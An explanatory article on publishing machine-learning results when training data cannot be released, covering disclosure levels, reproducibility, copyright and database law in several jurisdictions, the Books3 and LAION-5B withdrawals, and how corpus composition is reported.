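# Publishing machine-learning results when the training data cannot be released

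## What does it mean to publish a result without the training data?

A language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on a body of text called a pretraining corpus, which for the larger models contains trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). When researchers report that their model does something well, the corpus is part of the evidence, as patient records are in a drug trial. Often they are not allowed to release it. A newspaper publisher, for example, may let a university train on its archive but forbid it to pass the articles on. The publisher can set this condition because it is the rightsholder, the person or body that owns the copyright or a related right in a text. The researchers then publish the result, perhaps with the finished model, and readers have to judge it from a description of the data, such as how many billion tokens came from news, law and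 web pages.

How much they lose depends on what the description leaves out, and a corpus produces many records besides its text.

### From raw text to trained model

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus that the Allen Institute for AI built and then released almost in full, so it makes a good example. The team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Collecting data this way produces the raw text and, if somebody keeps one, a manifest, which is an itemised list of files, addresses or document identifiers, often with versions.

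The team then filtered out spam, non-English pages, and pages that were too short, too long or repetitive, which left 38.8 billion documents. The processing code, blocklists and thresholds record this step, and a developer can usually publish them without releasing any of the text.

To find exact copies, the team computed a hash of each document, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. Keeping one document per hash removed two thirds of the pool. This method misses near-copies, because the same article under a different page header has a different hash. The team caught many of those with a looser matching method, then cut repeated boilerplate, leaving 9.7 billion documents. Hashes are also useful after cleaning. A developer can publish a hash of the whole corpus before training as a commitment, which tells outsiders nothing about the text but prevents the developer from swapping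 it unnoticed later.

The team then decided how much of each source to use in training. Computer code made up 137 billion tokens of the stored pool, or about 1.5%. The team repeated it roughly three times, so code supplied 409 billion tokens of the training mix, or 6.9%. The team reduced web pages from 8.14 trillion tokens in the pool to 4.51 trillion in the mix. The share of training drawn from a source is its sampling weight, and readers cannot work it out just from how much text a developer stored.

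Training leaves logs, checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and the random seeds that fix the order of the documents. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026, *OPEN-1B*) released about as full a training record as possible for Open-1B, a small model from the company Gensyn: the dataset, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, the code, and a tool that lets anyone replay a single step and compare the result bit for bit.

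A configuration file records what a team planned to put in a corpus, which can differ from what the corpus contains. In *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026), the researchers configured PubMed, a database of medical papers, to supply 40% of a corpus, but the retrieval job failed without raising an error and PubMed supplied nothing. Another collection of papers ended up as 71% of the corpus, despite the researchers' own cap of 35%. The manifest they released with the corpus shows the actual mix, which a reader could not have learned from the configuration file. *Manacá-1B* (2026), on a Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes a precaution that takes little effort. The team stored every cleaned portion of the corpus with its source, a language tag for each document and a quality score, so that anyone who has the files can reconstruct the composition later.

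The word "domain" is ambiguous in all of these records. It can mean a web domain, such as example.com, or a subject domain, which is a field or kind of text such as law, news or code. Ettinger and colleagues use it both for the sites where copies of a page appear and for the topics their mix favours. Anyone can read a web domain from a page's address, but assigning a subject domain takes judgement, and at this scale a classifier usually does it. In *Polish ModernBERT* (2026), for example, a classifier put news at 18.7% of the tokens in the main corpus, a figure the researchers describe as approximate. That figure doesn't show how many newspapers the news came from.

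### Levels of disclosure

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places disclosures on a scale by what the developer hands over. The paper uses the scale to argue that current laws require too little disclosure to meet their aims, but the scale is useful apart from that argument.

| Level | What an outsider receives | What the outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
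| Documentation | Totals, types of source, cleaning steps, how the developer acquired the text | Judge whether the stated mix suits the claim, taking the statement on trust |
| Membership access | A yes or no to the question whether a given document is in the corpus | Look for one's own article, or for a test question, if the answers are honest |
| Subset access | Some of the data | See what the text is like and, if the sample is large and random, how representative it is |
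| Full access | All of the data | All of the above, and train on the same text again |

An aggregate report is a form of documentation that gives totals and shares for the training data but not the documents or the full source list. *IndustryLLM* (2026), Alibaba's paper on a model for industrial purchasing, includes a typical one. The corpus contains about 100 billion tokens: 5 billion from technical archives and national standards, 10 billion from marketplace records and buyers' inquiries, 25 billion from industrial web pages, and 60 billion of general text. Alibaba released the model's weights, but readers cannot tell from these four figures which websites the company used.

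Developers disclose the size of their training data more readily than anything else about it. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases against fixed criteria and found that 37 met the criterion for data size and three met the criterion for composition by domain. They also point out that naming Common Crawl as a source does not identify which of its pages the developer used.

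A published manifest that lists addresses or identifiers gives readers membership access, because they can look up whether a document was in the training data. If the addresses are public, readers can also fetch much of the text. A manifest that the developer keeps private gives the public nothing beyond whatever summary accompanies it, but the developer can still use it to answer a question about a particular article years later, or show it to an auditor.

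Membership access differs from a membership test, in which an outsider tries to determine whether a document was in the training data, usually from the finished model's behaviour. Shen and colleagues consider such tests hard, partly because a model can memorise a passage without ever reproducing it.

Their scale does not account for who receives the data, which is what matters most in a confidential audit. In such an audit, one outsider gets subset or full access to the withheld data and may publish findings but not the data itself. Everyone else still has only documentation, though it is now supported by someone who has seen the data. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a US district court ordered something similar, allowing data owners to inspect OpenAI's training data for unauthorised use of their work. Shen and colleagues warn that an inspector who simply searches for matching strings will miss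 paraphrases and translations. Even full access therefore settles a question only if the inspector knows what to look for.

### Re-run, rebuild and retest

Suppose a team trains one model on 100 billion tokens of public web text and a second on the same text with 5 billion tokens replaced by licensed articles from 40 newspapers. The models are otherwise identical. The second model scores three points higher on a reading test, and the team concludes that adding licensed news improves a model. It publishes its code and token totals but withholds the articles and the names of the newspapers.

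Anna's institute holds the same licence, so she obtains the same files, runs the same code and finds a gain of 2.9 points. This is a re-run, and it shows that the team reported its experiment correctly. The conclusion could still be wrong. If some of the newspapers had printed passages from the reading test along with the answers, Anna would have reproduced an inflated score. The presence of test questions or answers in the training data is called contamination.

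Ben has no licence, so he collects 5 billion tokens from the websites of 40 newspapers, matching the published description as closely as he can. He finds a gain of one point, which is hard to interpret. The original claim may have been too strong, his newspapers may be worse, or the licensed archive may include years that are no longer on the websites. The source list would help him narrow down the explanation, but he would need the articles themselves to settle it.

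Clara, in Oslo, cares less about the three points than about whether training on news helps at all. She trains a different model on Norwegian news and gives it a different test, which makes her study a retest. A gain would support the general conclusion more strongly than Anna's re-run could. If she finds none, the team's figures may still be correct for English. Withholding the articles prevents anyone without the licence from doing a re-run and weakens any rebuild, but it hardly affects a retest like Clara's.

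Scientists do not agree on the terms for repeating a study. *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (2023), a review of the terminology, found authors using the same terms for different concepts. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on the NeurIPS 2019 conference, uses a grid in which work is "reproducible" with the same data and analysis, "replicable" with different data, "robust" with a different analysis, and "generalisable" when both differ. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024), by contrast, replicability requires another team to write its own code, whether or not the data change. There is firmer agreement about "reproducibility", which the Association for Computing Machinery and the US National Academies both now tie to the same input data, according to *Stability is Stable* (2023). Anna's study fits that definition,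 and Clara's is generalisable work if it succeeds. Ben's does not fit the grid, because he was aiming for the same data and cannot tell how close he came.

Even retraining on identical files does not normally produce an identical model. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which a chip adds a long series of numbers affects the last digits, and different chips use different orders. Donaghy and colleagues removed the discrepancy by fixing the order of every operation, which made the computation somewhat slower. Such small differences between models probably matter little for a claim about test scores, but they matter more to someone who wants proof that a model was trained only on the declared data. As Donaghy and colleagues note, a few added documents are enough to plant a hidden behaviour.

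Researchers can sometimes rebuild training data that were described but not released. *DenseOn with the LateOn* (2026), for example, reassembled the training mixture of mGTE, an earlier search model, by tracking down 34 sources, all of them public. If one had been a licensed archive, the rebuilt mixture would have been incomplete.

The closest real counterpart to the newspaper example is Soofi S, a German-English model that Droste, Fitzek and colleagues describe in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026). They trained it partly on Genios, a commercially licensed collection of 193 million articles from 916 German newspapers and trade publications. Before the main run, they compared twelve data mixes by training a small model on each for 100 billion tokens. The winning mix drew 0.8% of its tokens from Genios, and the mix with the most Genios, 1.2%, tied for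 last place. We can't infer much about the value of news from either result, because the shares of web pages, PDFs and translated text changed at the same time. To isolate the effect of news, someone would have to run the invented experiment for real, and they would need the Genios licence to do it.

### Four reasons for withholding

Developers withhold training data because of licences, privacy, safety or commercial secrecy, and these reasons justify withholding different amounts of information. For example, a licence may permit training but forbid sharing copies. That justifies withholding the text and, in some cases, the list of sources. It gives much less reason to withhold cleaning code or sampling weights, which contain none of the licensed text.

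Privacy concerns the people who appear in the text, and a developer can sometimes protect them by removing documents. Ettinger and colleagues removed 4.9% of their remaining PDFs when they screened for personal information, and released what was left after further cleaning. Developers may also withhold text for safety reasons if it would help somebody do harm, as a collection of laboratory protocols for dangerous pathogens might. In that case, even publishing a list of the documents' web addresses could be too dangerous.

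Commercial secrecy restricts disclosure the most. Developers want to protect the recipe itself, so they may object even to an aggregate report. When California passed a law requiring high-level summaries of training data, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued to block it. According to Shen and colleagues, the company's complaint called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

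Licence limits are easy to confuse with secrecy, since a developer may have both motives and mention only the more respectable one. Checking how much else the developer withholds can help distinguish them. Genios made up 1.3% of the first and longest phase of Soofi S's training, and Droste and colleagues report its contents only in aggregate. For every other source, they give the name, token count, number of passes and resulting share, and they estimate that outsiders can reconstruct about 99% of the mixture. A developer who cites a newspaper licence but also withholds the sampling weight of Wikipedia must have another reason for withholding that weight.

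## Why can the text or the source list not be released?

A developer who may not share a text can usually still say where it came from. Copyright covers the way an author expresses something, not facts such as which archive supplied 5 billion tokens. But some contracts forbid a developer to name the supplier, so what a team may publish depends on how it obtained the text. The table gives the usual position for five common sources, though a particular contract can change any of the answers.

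| How the team got the text | Share the text? | Name the source? | Publish hashes? | Publish statistics? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought or subscribed to it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Collected it from a platform with terms of use | Usually no, though some platforms allow lists of identifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Used a national library's legal-deposit collection | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Signed a deal with a confidentiality clause | No | Not if the clause covers the deal's existence | Risky, because matches can reveal the supplier | Yes, if the figures do not point to one supplier |
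| Copied it from the open web without a licence | No, unless an exception applies | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### How the restrictions arise

When a university subscribes to a newspaper archive, the contract normally forbids it to give copies to outsiders. In the United States, such contracts can also remove researchers' rights under fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Authors Alliance, an American non-profit that represents authors, objects that this puts US scholars at a disadvantage, because more than forty countries expressly reserve text-mining rights for scientific research. A team can still name the archive and count its tokens without breaking a ban on sharing copies.

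Platforms' terms of use can restrict collecting or sharing text. YouTube's terms forbid automated access without permission, even to videos uploaded under an open licence, so a transcript may be hard to collect even when it is free to share. Twitter's developer policy long barred researchers from publishing downloadable sets of tweets. Within limits, they could still publish the tweets' identification numbers as an itemised source list, which others could use to fetch the text from Twitter.

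A developer who broke a platform's terms has another reason not to name the platform, because doing so would admit the breach. In Singapore, the developer could also lose a legal defence. The copyright exception for data analysis there requires lawful access, and the statute gives breach of a database's terms of use as an example of access that is not lawful. The Singapore Academy of Law, in *Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception 2025* (2026), recommends expressly extending this to any breach of contract, except for terms that the law already makes void. A developer's fear of these consequences may be reasonable, but it is different from a licence condition that prohibits release.

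Legal-deposit laws in many countries require publishers to give their national library a copy of what they publish. The library may use those copies only for purposes set by law. In Germany, for example, libraries may let readers consult works at terminals on the premises and, for non-commercial purposes, copy up to 10% of a work per session. A sceptical reader could look up one book from a corpus this way, but could not assemble the corpus. Naming the collection is seldom a problem. De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) named the Norwegian broadcasters and newspaper groups that supplied text beyond the legal deposit in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, although they did not release the models trained on the protected material.

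Confidentiality clauses are the main contractual reason for omitting a supplier's name. Some cover only the price and terms of a deal, while others cover its existence. In 2024 Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, named Microsoft as a buyer of access to its content, whereas Wiley, another academic publisher, reported $23 million from a deal with a technology company it did not name.

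A clause that requires the developer to keep the supplier's identity secret can also restrict hashes and statistics. Suppose the supplier is a newspaper whose articles are online. Anyone who knows how the developer cleaned the text can clean and hash the same articles, then look for matches in the developer's published list. A figure such as "2 billion tokens of Icelandic financial news" would also reveal the supplier, since few companies could have provided that much text of that kind. The developer could avoid this by reporting one total for all its licensed news.

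Writers may be entitled to know how their articles are used even when that information is kept from the public. The European Union's copyright directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), requires publishers and others who exploit authors' work to keep the authors informed about that use. Its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its provisions, state that a non-disclosure agreement with a third party should not override this duty. A freelance journalist might therefore learn that a publisher had licensed her articles to an AI developer, even though readers of the developer's paper could not.

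Most of the web carries no licence. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) explains that this makes a web corpus hard to publish because it is difficult to establish where a page's text originated, nobody can ask millions of owners for consent, and republishing without consent infringes copyright and can violate privacy. An open licence on a web corpus may not help, because it often covers only the compilation and not the texts inside it.

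Gienapp and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by accepting only documents with explicit open licences. They started with the 112 billion German tokens in an existing open collection, and their stricter rules on licensing and quality left 70 billion. Other sources brought the total to 154.56 billion, 47% of it news. Most of that news is old. The largest source, a German newspaper portal, covers 1671 to 1994 and contributes only editions in the public domain. A team that wants much recent German journalism will probably have to license it or copy it without a licence, and either way it can't simply release the text. The researchers also didn't audit the licences that libraries and other institutions had assigned, so some could be wrong.

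Publishing the addresses of web pages is much easier to defend. The directive gives press publishers a right over the online use of their articles, but that right does not cover hyperlinks or "individual words or very short extracts".

### Does a ban on sharing also cover the source list?

Copyright restrictions on redistributing the text do not prevent a developer from naming its sources. The Singapore Academy of Law, citing a 2011 judgment of Singapore's Court of Appeal, notes that information and data cannot be the subject of copyright. The European Union directive likewise recognises that copyright law does not require permission to mine "mere facts or data". *Training data access*, a post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, distinguishes a duty to make training data available, which is often hard to meet, from a duty to disclose what the data are, which a developer can always meet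 at some level of detail. The developers of Soofi S made such a disclosure for the Genios newspaper articles.

Publishing an itemised list of sources needs more care than naming a supplier, because somebody may own the list. European law gives the maker of a database a right separate from copyright if collecting, checking or presenting the contents took substantial investment. University of Göttingen (2021) training slides cite a German case about a list of poem titles, which a professor and assistants had compiled for statistical work at a cost of €34,900. Their university held the right in the list. The case shows that a team might not be free to republish a whole list even if its entries are facts, such as titles, with no copyright of their own.

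Whether the source list for a training corpus can be published depends partly on who compiled it. If the researchers compiled it themselves, they or their university will normally hold any database right and can agree to publish the list. If a vendor sold them an archive with a catalogue of 40,000 titles, republishing the catalogue might infringe the vendor's right. Under the German Copyright Act, this right covers the whole database or a substantial part of it and lasts 15 years. It is not a reason to withhold the vendor's name or the number of titles.

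Very detailed statistics raise a similar question. The Singapore Academy of Law points out that authors express ideas partly through word choice, word order and even word frequency. A count of the tokens in a million articles reveals none of this, but a patient reader could probably reassemble much of a novel from a table of every ten-word sequence in it and how often each occurs. The figures in an aggregate report are usually far less detailed than such a table.

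A redistribution ban does not justify withholding the source list, so a paper that cites only the ban has left out another reason, perhaps a confidentiality clause, a vendor's database right or a fear of lawsuits. The researchers can normally say which applies without revealing a name, for example by writing that one supplier's contract forbids identifying it. Readers would then know that the other sources should be listed.

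### Who may receive a copy to check the results?

Several legal systems let researchers keep or share copies for verification even when they may not publish them. The rules differ in who may receive a copy and in whether a publisher can remove the permission by contract.

Article 3 of the European Union directive applies to research organisations, such as universities, and to institutions such as libraries and archives. It lets them copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis of digital text or data) in scientific research, provided they have lawful access to the works. Under Article 3(2), they must store the copies securely and may keep them for research, "including for the verification of research results". Article 3 does not give them a right to share the copies with anyone else. The recitals allow member states to appoint trusted bodies to store copies, but leave peer review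 and joint research to an older exception that was optional for each state, so a reviewer's access depends on national law.

Article 7(1) makes contract terms unenforceable if they contradict Article 3, so a publisher cannot use a subscription contract to stop a university from mining an archive or keeping a copy for verification. But Article 3 does not permit the university to pass that copy on, so it does not prevent the publisher from objecting if the university does. Companies get less protection because they have to rely on Article 4, which lets owners opt out and allows copies to be kept only as long as mining requires. Article 4 does not mention verification, and Article 7(1) does not make contract terms unenforceable for contradicting Article 4.

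German law goes further than the directive on sharing. Under Section 60d(4) of the Copyright Act, in the World Intellectual Property Organization's English translation, two groups may receive access to copies made for non-commercial research: "a specifically delimited circle of persons" doing joint research, and individual outsiders monitoring the quality of the research. Access must end when the joint work or the check is finished. Section 60d(5) lets research organisations and libraries, but not researchers working on their own, keep copies with suitable security for as long as the research or the quality check requires. Section 60g prevents publishers from relying on contracts that restrict these uses.

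This could help Ben, who had no licence in the invented newspaper study. If the original team worked at a German university and made its copies under section 60d, it could give him access to those copies to check the result, even if the publishers' contracts prohibited sharing. But the section does not specify what counts as monitoring quality. Reading articles to look for test questions seems to qualify, while training a second model on all 5 billion tokens is less certain to.

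In September 2024 a court of first instance in Hamburg held that LAION, a German non-profit that builds training datasets, could rely on the exception in section 60d. According to Morrison Foerster's *To Scrape or Not to Scrape?*, the photographer Robert Kneschke had objected that LAION copied his pictures from a stock-photo website to create a dataset. The ruling supports copying to build a research corpus, but it does not give permission to publish the copies.

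Singapore's rule is open to companies as well as universities. Section 244 of the Copyright Act 2021, reproduced in LawPlayer's *Copying or communicating for computational data analysis*, allows a person to copy works for computational data analysis, which includes training AI. They may supply the copies to others only for "verifying the results" of their own analysis, or for collaborative research or study related to it. The section does not limit verifiers to academics, and supplying copies in this way does not count as publication. According to SMU Libraries, a contract cannot exclude or restrict the exception.

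The Singapore Academy of Law concludes that the permission covers only copying and communication that happen in Singapore, so it might not protect an international team that sends its corpus to a reviewer in Berlin. The Academy also finds no express permission to give copies to a contractor who performs the analysis on X's behalf, and recommends adding one. It reads the section as allowing a verifier to see the cleaned version of the text as well as the original, because poor preparation can produce poor results and a verifier may need to inspect how X prepared the copy.

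The American exemption deals with a narrower obstacle, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's (DMCA) ban on breaking the digital locks on works such as e-books and films. The government reconsiders exemptions every three years, and the current set is in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024). According to the Association of Research Libraries' *Public Policy Briefing*, the previous exemption for text and data mining let researchers share a corpus only to collaborate on their own projects or to verify findings. Researchers at other higher-education institutions may now use the corpus for new, independent research or teaching. They receive credentials for the host institution's servers and may not take a copy away.

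That arrangement would suit an outside check well, since the researchers who built the corpus can keep control of it. But the conditions exclude many corpora. The institution must lawfully acquire each film or e-book and own it or license it in perpetuity, according to Open Casebook's *Week 11*, a set of law-course materials. An ordinary annual subscription would not satisfy this requirement. Authors Alliance's *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) adds that the institution must have adequate security. The exemption also removes liability only for breaking the lock. Researchers still need fair use or a licence for the copying itself, and a library contract may have ruled out fair use.

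### What happened when Books3 and LAION-5B were withdrawn?

In 2020 the developer Shawn Presser released Books3, a plain-text collection of nearly 200,000 books from a pirate site. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, included the collection in the Pile, a public pretraining corpus, with a sampling weight of about 12%. Meta used Books3 to train the first Llama model. In August 2023 the site hosting Books3 removed it after a complaint from the Rights Alliance, a Danish group that represents rightsholders.

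The list of books became easier to consult once the text was no longer available. In September 2023 *The Atlantic* published a searchable database of about 183,000 of the titles, compiled by the journalist Alex Reisner. Authors could look up their own work but could not download any of the books. An index was not hard to publish, even though distributing the text was unlawful.

Studies that used the Pile lost part of their evidence. EleutherAI had trained the Pythia family of models on it and released their checkpoints and the order of the training data, so that researchers could trace when a model memorised a passage. After the withdrawal, the official host no longer provided the original text, so anyone starting such a study depended on copies that others had kept. Some researchers used a version without Books3 and four other parts. Training on that version is a rebuild, and the missing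 books are one possible cause of any difference from the original results.

LAION-5B contained 5.85 billion captioned links to images, but not the images themselves. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that he suspected of leading to child sexual abuse material, and outside organisations confirmed about a thousand of them. LAION took the dataset offline that month for reasons of safety and criminal law, not licensing, since people could use the list to find the images.

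LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. Child-protection organisations had supplied links and image hashes, so LAION could remove 2,236 matching links without looking at the pictures. For the eight months before that release, researchers had no official source for a dataset that many had chosen because it was public. *Reproducible Scaling Laws for Contrastive Language-Image Learning* (2022), for example, used up to 2 billion of its image-text pairs to measure how image models improve with size.

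The deletions, about one link in 2.6 million, should make little difference to such a study. Dead links are a more serious obstacle to repeating it. LAION never stored the pictures for others to download, so a team that starts from the cleaned list today can get only those that are still online, and website owners may have replaced some of them since the original researchers downloaded them.

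## What do papers report instead of the data?

A team that cannot release its text usually publishes statistics about it. The most useful ones describe the composition of the corpus, meaning how much of the text came from each source or concerns each subject. Researchers measure composition in several ways, so the same books can make up 0.4% of a corpus by one count and 22% by another. To compare two papers, a reader has to know how each team divided its corpus and what it counted.

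### Sources, web domains and subject domains

Dividing a corpus by named source takes little judgement, because a team knows where it got each file. *Polish ModernBERT*, which describes a family of models for analysing Polish text, lists three sources totalling 44.5 billion tokens: a curated collection of Polish documents, the October 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, and FineTranslations, a public dataset derived from web pages in many languages.

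Readers can learn little about subject matter from the names, since any of the three sources could contain news or law. To estimate the subjects, the researchers trained a classifier on about 15 GB of Polish text from public sources that each dealt with a known subject. The classifier assigns each document to the most likely of 19 subject domains based on its words, giving more weight to words that are rare in other documents. The researchers merged the 19 domains into eight broader ones and added up the tokens in each. The last two columns of the table give the shares of news and law in each source's tokens.

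| Source | Share of bytes | Share of tokens | News | Law and public affairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated collection | 35.5% | 35.5% | 8% | 22% |
| Common Crawl | 35.5% | 36.6% | 28% | 6% |
| FineTranslations | 28.9% | 27.9% | 20% | 8% |
| Whole corpus | 100% | 100% | 18.7% | 12.2% |

The classifier labelled about 8.3 billion tokens as news, more than half of them from Common Crawl, although none of the three sources is a news source by name. A reader given only the source names would not have known that news was the largest category.

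The classifier chose the right label for 78% of the documents in a validation set, and its mistakes may not cancel out when estimating each subject's share of the corpus. Suppose 10% of a corpus is news, and a classifier correctly labels 80% of the news but also labels 10% of the other text as news. The estimated news share would be 17%, with 8 points from actual news and 9 from other text. Accuracy may also be lower on messy web pages than on text from sources with one clear subject. Merging the labels into broad categories helps, because confusing two subjects within the same category no longer affects the estimate.

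Counting web domains avoids such mistakes, but it works only for documents that come with an address. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's in My Big Data?*, built tools to count and search the contents of ten large corpora. At the time, developers typically described how they had made such a corpus but did not document its contents. Five of the ten had addresses. In C4, a cleaned collection of English web pages, the New York Times was the largest source but supplied less than 0.05% of the pages. In mC4-en, a much larger English collection, google.com supplied more than 5% of the documents. One address that hosts pictures for online shops accounted for about 6% of LAION-2B-en, a set of image captions.

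Corpora described as "web pages" differ widely in how much they rely on a few sites. A list of the ten largest web domains would reveal a fair amount about mC4-en but almost nothing about C4.

An exact count can still be hard to interpret if the unit is unclear. Elazar and colleagues attribute more than 12% of the documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data for Meta's first Llama model, to the preprint site arXiv. RedPajama has 930 million documents, so 12% would be more than 110 million papers, but arXiv held only a little over two million. The researchers counted web domains by token as well as by document, so the 12% is probably a share of tokens, and perhaps only of the text that had a web address.

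### Documents, words and tokens

The reported size of a corpus depends heavily on the unit used. For example, the corpus that de la Rosa and colleagues built for their study of copyrighted Norwegian text contains 125 million documents, or 82 billion words, including books and newspapers that publishers control.

| Part of the corpus | Documents | Share of documents | Words | Share of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
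| Publisher-controlled books | 0.5 million | 0.4% | 18.1 billion | 22.1% |
| Publisher-controlled newspapers | 46.8 million | 37.3% | 9.0 billion | 11.0% |
| Everything else | 78.0 million | 62.3% | 55.0 billion | 67.0% |

The average book has about 37,000 words and the average newspaper document about 190, so although newspapers outnumber books by 95 to one in documents, books contain twice as many words. The word count is closer to what a model learns from, but a writers' union asking how many works the team used would need the document count. In an extreme case, a single document in the Pile, an encyclopedia of the social sciences from Books3, has 28 million tokens, as much text as 67,000 average pages of C4.

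Token counts depend on the model, because different models split text differently. The larger Polish models use a vocabulary of 128,256 word pieces, and the smaller ones use 50,008. A larger vocabulary usually produces fewer tokens from the same text. The researchers counted 44.5 billion tokens with the smaller vocabulary, so the total would probably be lower for the larger models. Byte counts do not depend on the vocabulary, although accented letters and non-Latin scripts take up more bytes per letter than plain English.

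None of these units measures how often a model was trained on the text. Alibaba's *IndustryLLM* reports about 40 billion stored tokens of industrial text and 60 billion of general text. The company used them in a ratio of 4 to 6 in the main phase of training, matching the stored amounts, then changed the ratio to 2 to 8 in the final phase to preserve the model's skill in mathematics, logic and code. It went through the text several times and stopped when the model's prediction error settled, but the paper does not give the length of each phase. Readers can therefore tell only that industrial text supplied between 20% and 40% of the training.

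The Polish models trained first on all three sources and later on the curated collection alone, with extra copies of Wikipedia, legal texts and consumer reviews. The curated text therefore made up a larger share of training than its 35.5% share of the stored tokens. The Pile, by contrast, includes the extra copies in its stored data. Elazar and colleagues report that more than 60% of its documents are duplicates, so a count of its stored documents already reflects the sampling weights.

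### What can a reader learn from four totals?

Alibaba's researchers divide their corpus into four classes and list what they do not provide for each, so their paper is a useful test of an aggregate report.

| Source class | Stored tokens | Missing information includes | Stated position on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial web pages | 25 billion | Volume before filtering, cutoff date, languages, filter thresholds | Source-specific terms apply; not redistributed |
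| Technical archives and standards, some of them purchased | 5 billion | Named types of source, document count, cutoff date for standards | Source-specific terms apply; not redistributed |
| Marketplace records and buyers' inquiries | 10 billion | Date range, mix of products and inquiries, cleaning steps | Internal data with identities removed; not redistributed |
| General text | 60 billion | Names and versions of the corpora, languages | Source-specific terms apply |

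Alibaba may be withholding much of the text because of licence terms and the marketplace records to protect buyers' privacy, but neither reason explains why it omits document counts, cutoff dates and filter thresholds. The most puzzling omission concerns the general text, which makes up 60% of the stored corpus. The researchers describe it as a selection of general corpora without naming any of them.

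Papers may leave out details about their data because of secrecy, but also because of poor record-keeping. The researchers write that the records for a complete reproduction are "not available in the materials underlying this report". They also say that, without a fixed manifest of the experiment, they cannot attribute the results to their data work with full confidence. The missing items include the revision and hash of the final manifest for the text that Alibaba rewrote. If they had published that hash, an auditor could later have used it to check the manifest.

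The rewriting makes the four totals harder to interpret. Alibaba used its own Qwen models to rewrite more than 40 million texts, about 20 billion tokens, so roughly half of the 40 billion tokens of industrial text are machine-written. Readers cannot tell how many of the rewritten tokens belong to each source class, or whether the rewritten texts replaced the originals or were added to them.

In one of the paper's examples, the Qwen model turned a rambling web discussion about the difference between optical fibre and broadband into an encyclopedia article, adding historical dates, figures for signal loss and official speed thresholds. The researchers note that these additions need sources and that the new explanation of how light enters a fibre confuses two angles. They offer the article as an illustration and have not confirmed that it was in the final corpus. If such rewrites are common,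 though, "industrial web pages" describes the source material better than it describes the training text.

The level of detail is uneven. Alibaba reports that technical manuals and training material accounted for 22% of its rewriting by genre, industry blogs for 16% and product specification sheets for 2%, but it doesn't name any websites.

Readers also have to trust the company's account of contamination. Alibaba removed exact matches with IndustryBench, its own test of industrial knowledge, from the training data, then searched for word sequences shared with IndustryBench or 13 academic benchmarks. The researchers warn that this method misses paraphrases, which is a particular concern in a corpus with so much rewritten text. They had also used the model's mistakes on IndustryBench to decide what data to create, so they treat that test as a development tool. Outsiders cannot repeat the search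 because Alibaba released neither the corpus nor the filtering code.

The extra pretraining on this corpus seems to have helped. The researchers fine-tuned two models in the same way, one with the extra pretraining and one without. The first turned 14.83% of 4,747 purchasing requests into exactly the right structured query, and the second 11.86%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 2.11 to 3.86 percentage points. But because the test compares the whole corpus with none of it, either the standards or the marketplace records, which nobody outside Alibaba has, might have produced most of the gain. Readers can't tell which from the token totals.

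### Measuring what restricted text adds

De la Rosa and colleagues set out to separate such effects for Norwegian books and newspapers. In late 2023, Norwegian rightsholders' organisations had asked the government for compensation if developers trained models on their works. The culture ministry wanted evidence before it designed a scheme, so it instructed the National Library to provide some. The library worked with the University of Oslo and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

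The researchers built a base corpus of 40 billion words, which excluded the publisher-controlled books and newspapers, and an extended corpus of 82 billion words, which included them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on each, using the same settings and about 256 billion tokens, or roughly three passes through the base corpus and two through the extended one. They then repeated the comparison with models that started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English.

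To compare kinds of text, the researchers took the model they had trained from scratch on the base corpus and trained nine copies of it for 10,000 more steps, each on a different selection of restricted text, such as fiction or newspapers. Most of the books were already labelled with their original language, but many had no genre label, so the researchers used a classifier with 98% accuracy to separate fiction from non-fiction. They also trained four models to follow instructions. In all, they produced 17 models and used 270,000 hours of processor time.

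The researchers tested the models on 28 tasks in nine groups, including summarising, translation and Norwegian grammar. For each task, they tried several prompts and numbers of worked examples, kept the best result, and converted it to a scale from 0 to 100. They then averaged the results within each group and added the nine averages to get the total score.

| Model | Total score | Change from base model |
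|---|---|---|
| Base | 414.0 | |
| Extended | 441.8 | +6.7% |
| Base, then non-fiction and newspapers | 441.0 | +6.5% |
| Base, then newspapers | 440.4 | +6.4% |
| Base, then all books | 427.3 | +3.2% |
| Base, then translated books | 409.5 | −1.1% |
| Base, then fiction | 408.2 | −1.4% |

De la Rosa and colleagues write that fiction was the only addition that lowered the total score, but in their detailed scores, the model trained with translated books also scored below the base model.

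The 6.7% gain does not isolate the effect of the restricted text, because about 15 billion of the 42 billion extra words in the extended corpus are web pages, computer code, Wikipedia articles and other unrestricted text. The researchers kept other languages and code in fixed proportion to Norwegian, so when they added Norwegian books they also added more of everything else.

The models with extra training had 10,000 more steps than the base model, so some of their improvement may have come simply from training longer. Comparing them with one another is fairer because they all had the same starting point and number of steps. In that comparison, the model given extra training on newspapers finished 32 points ahead of the one given extra training on fiction.

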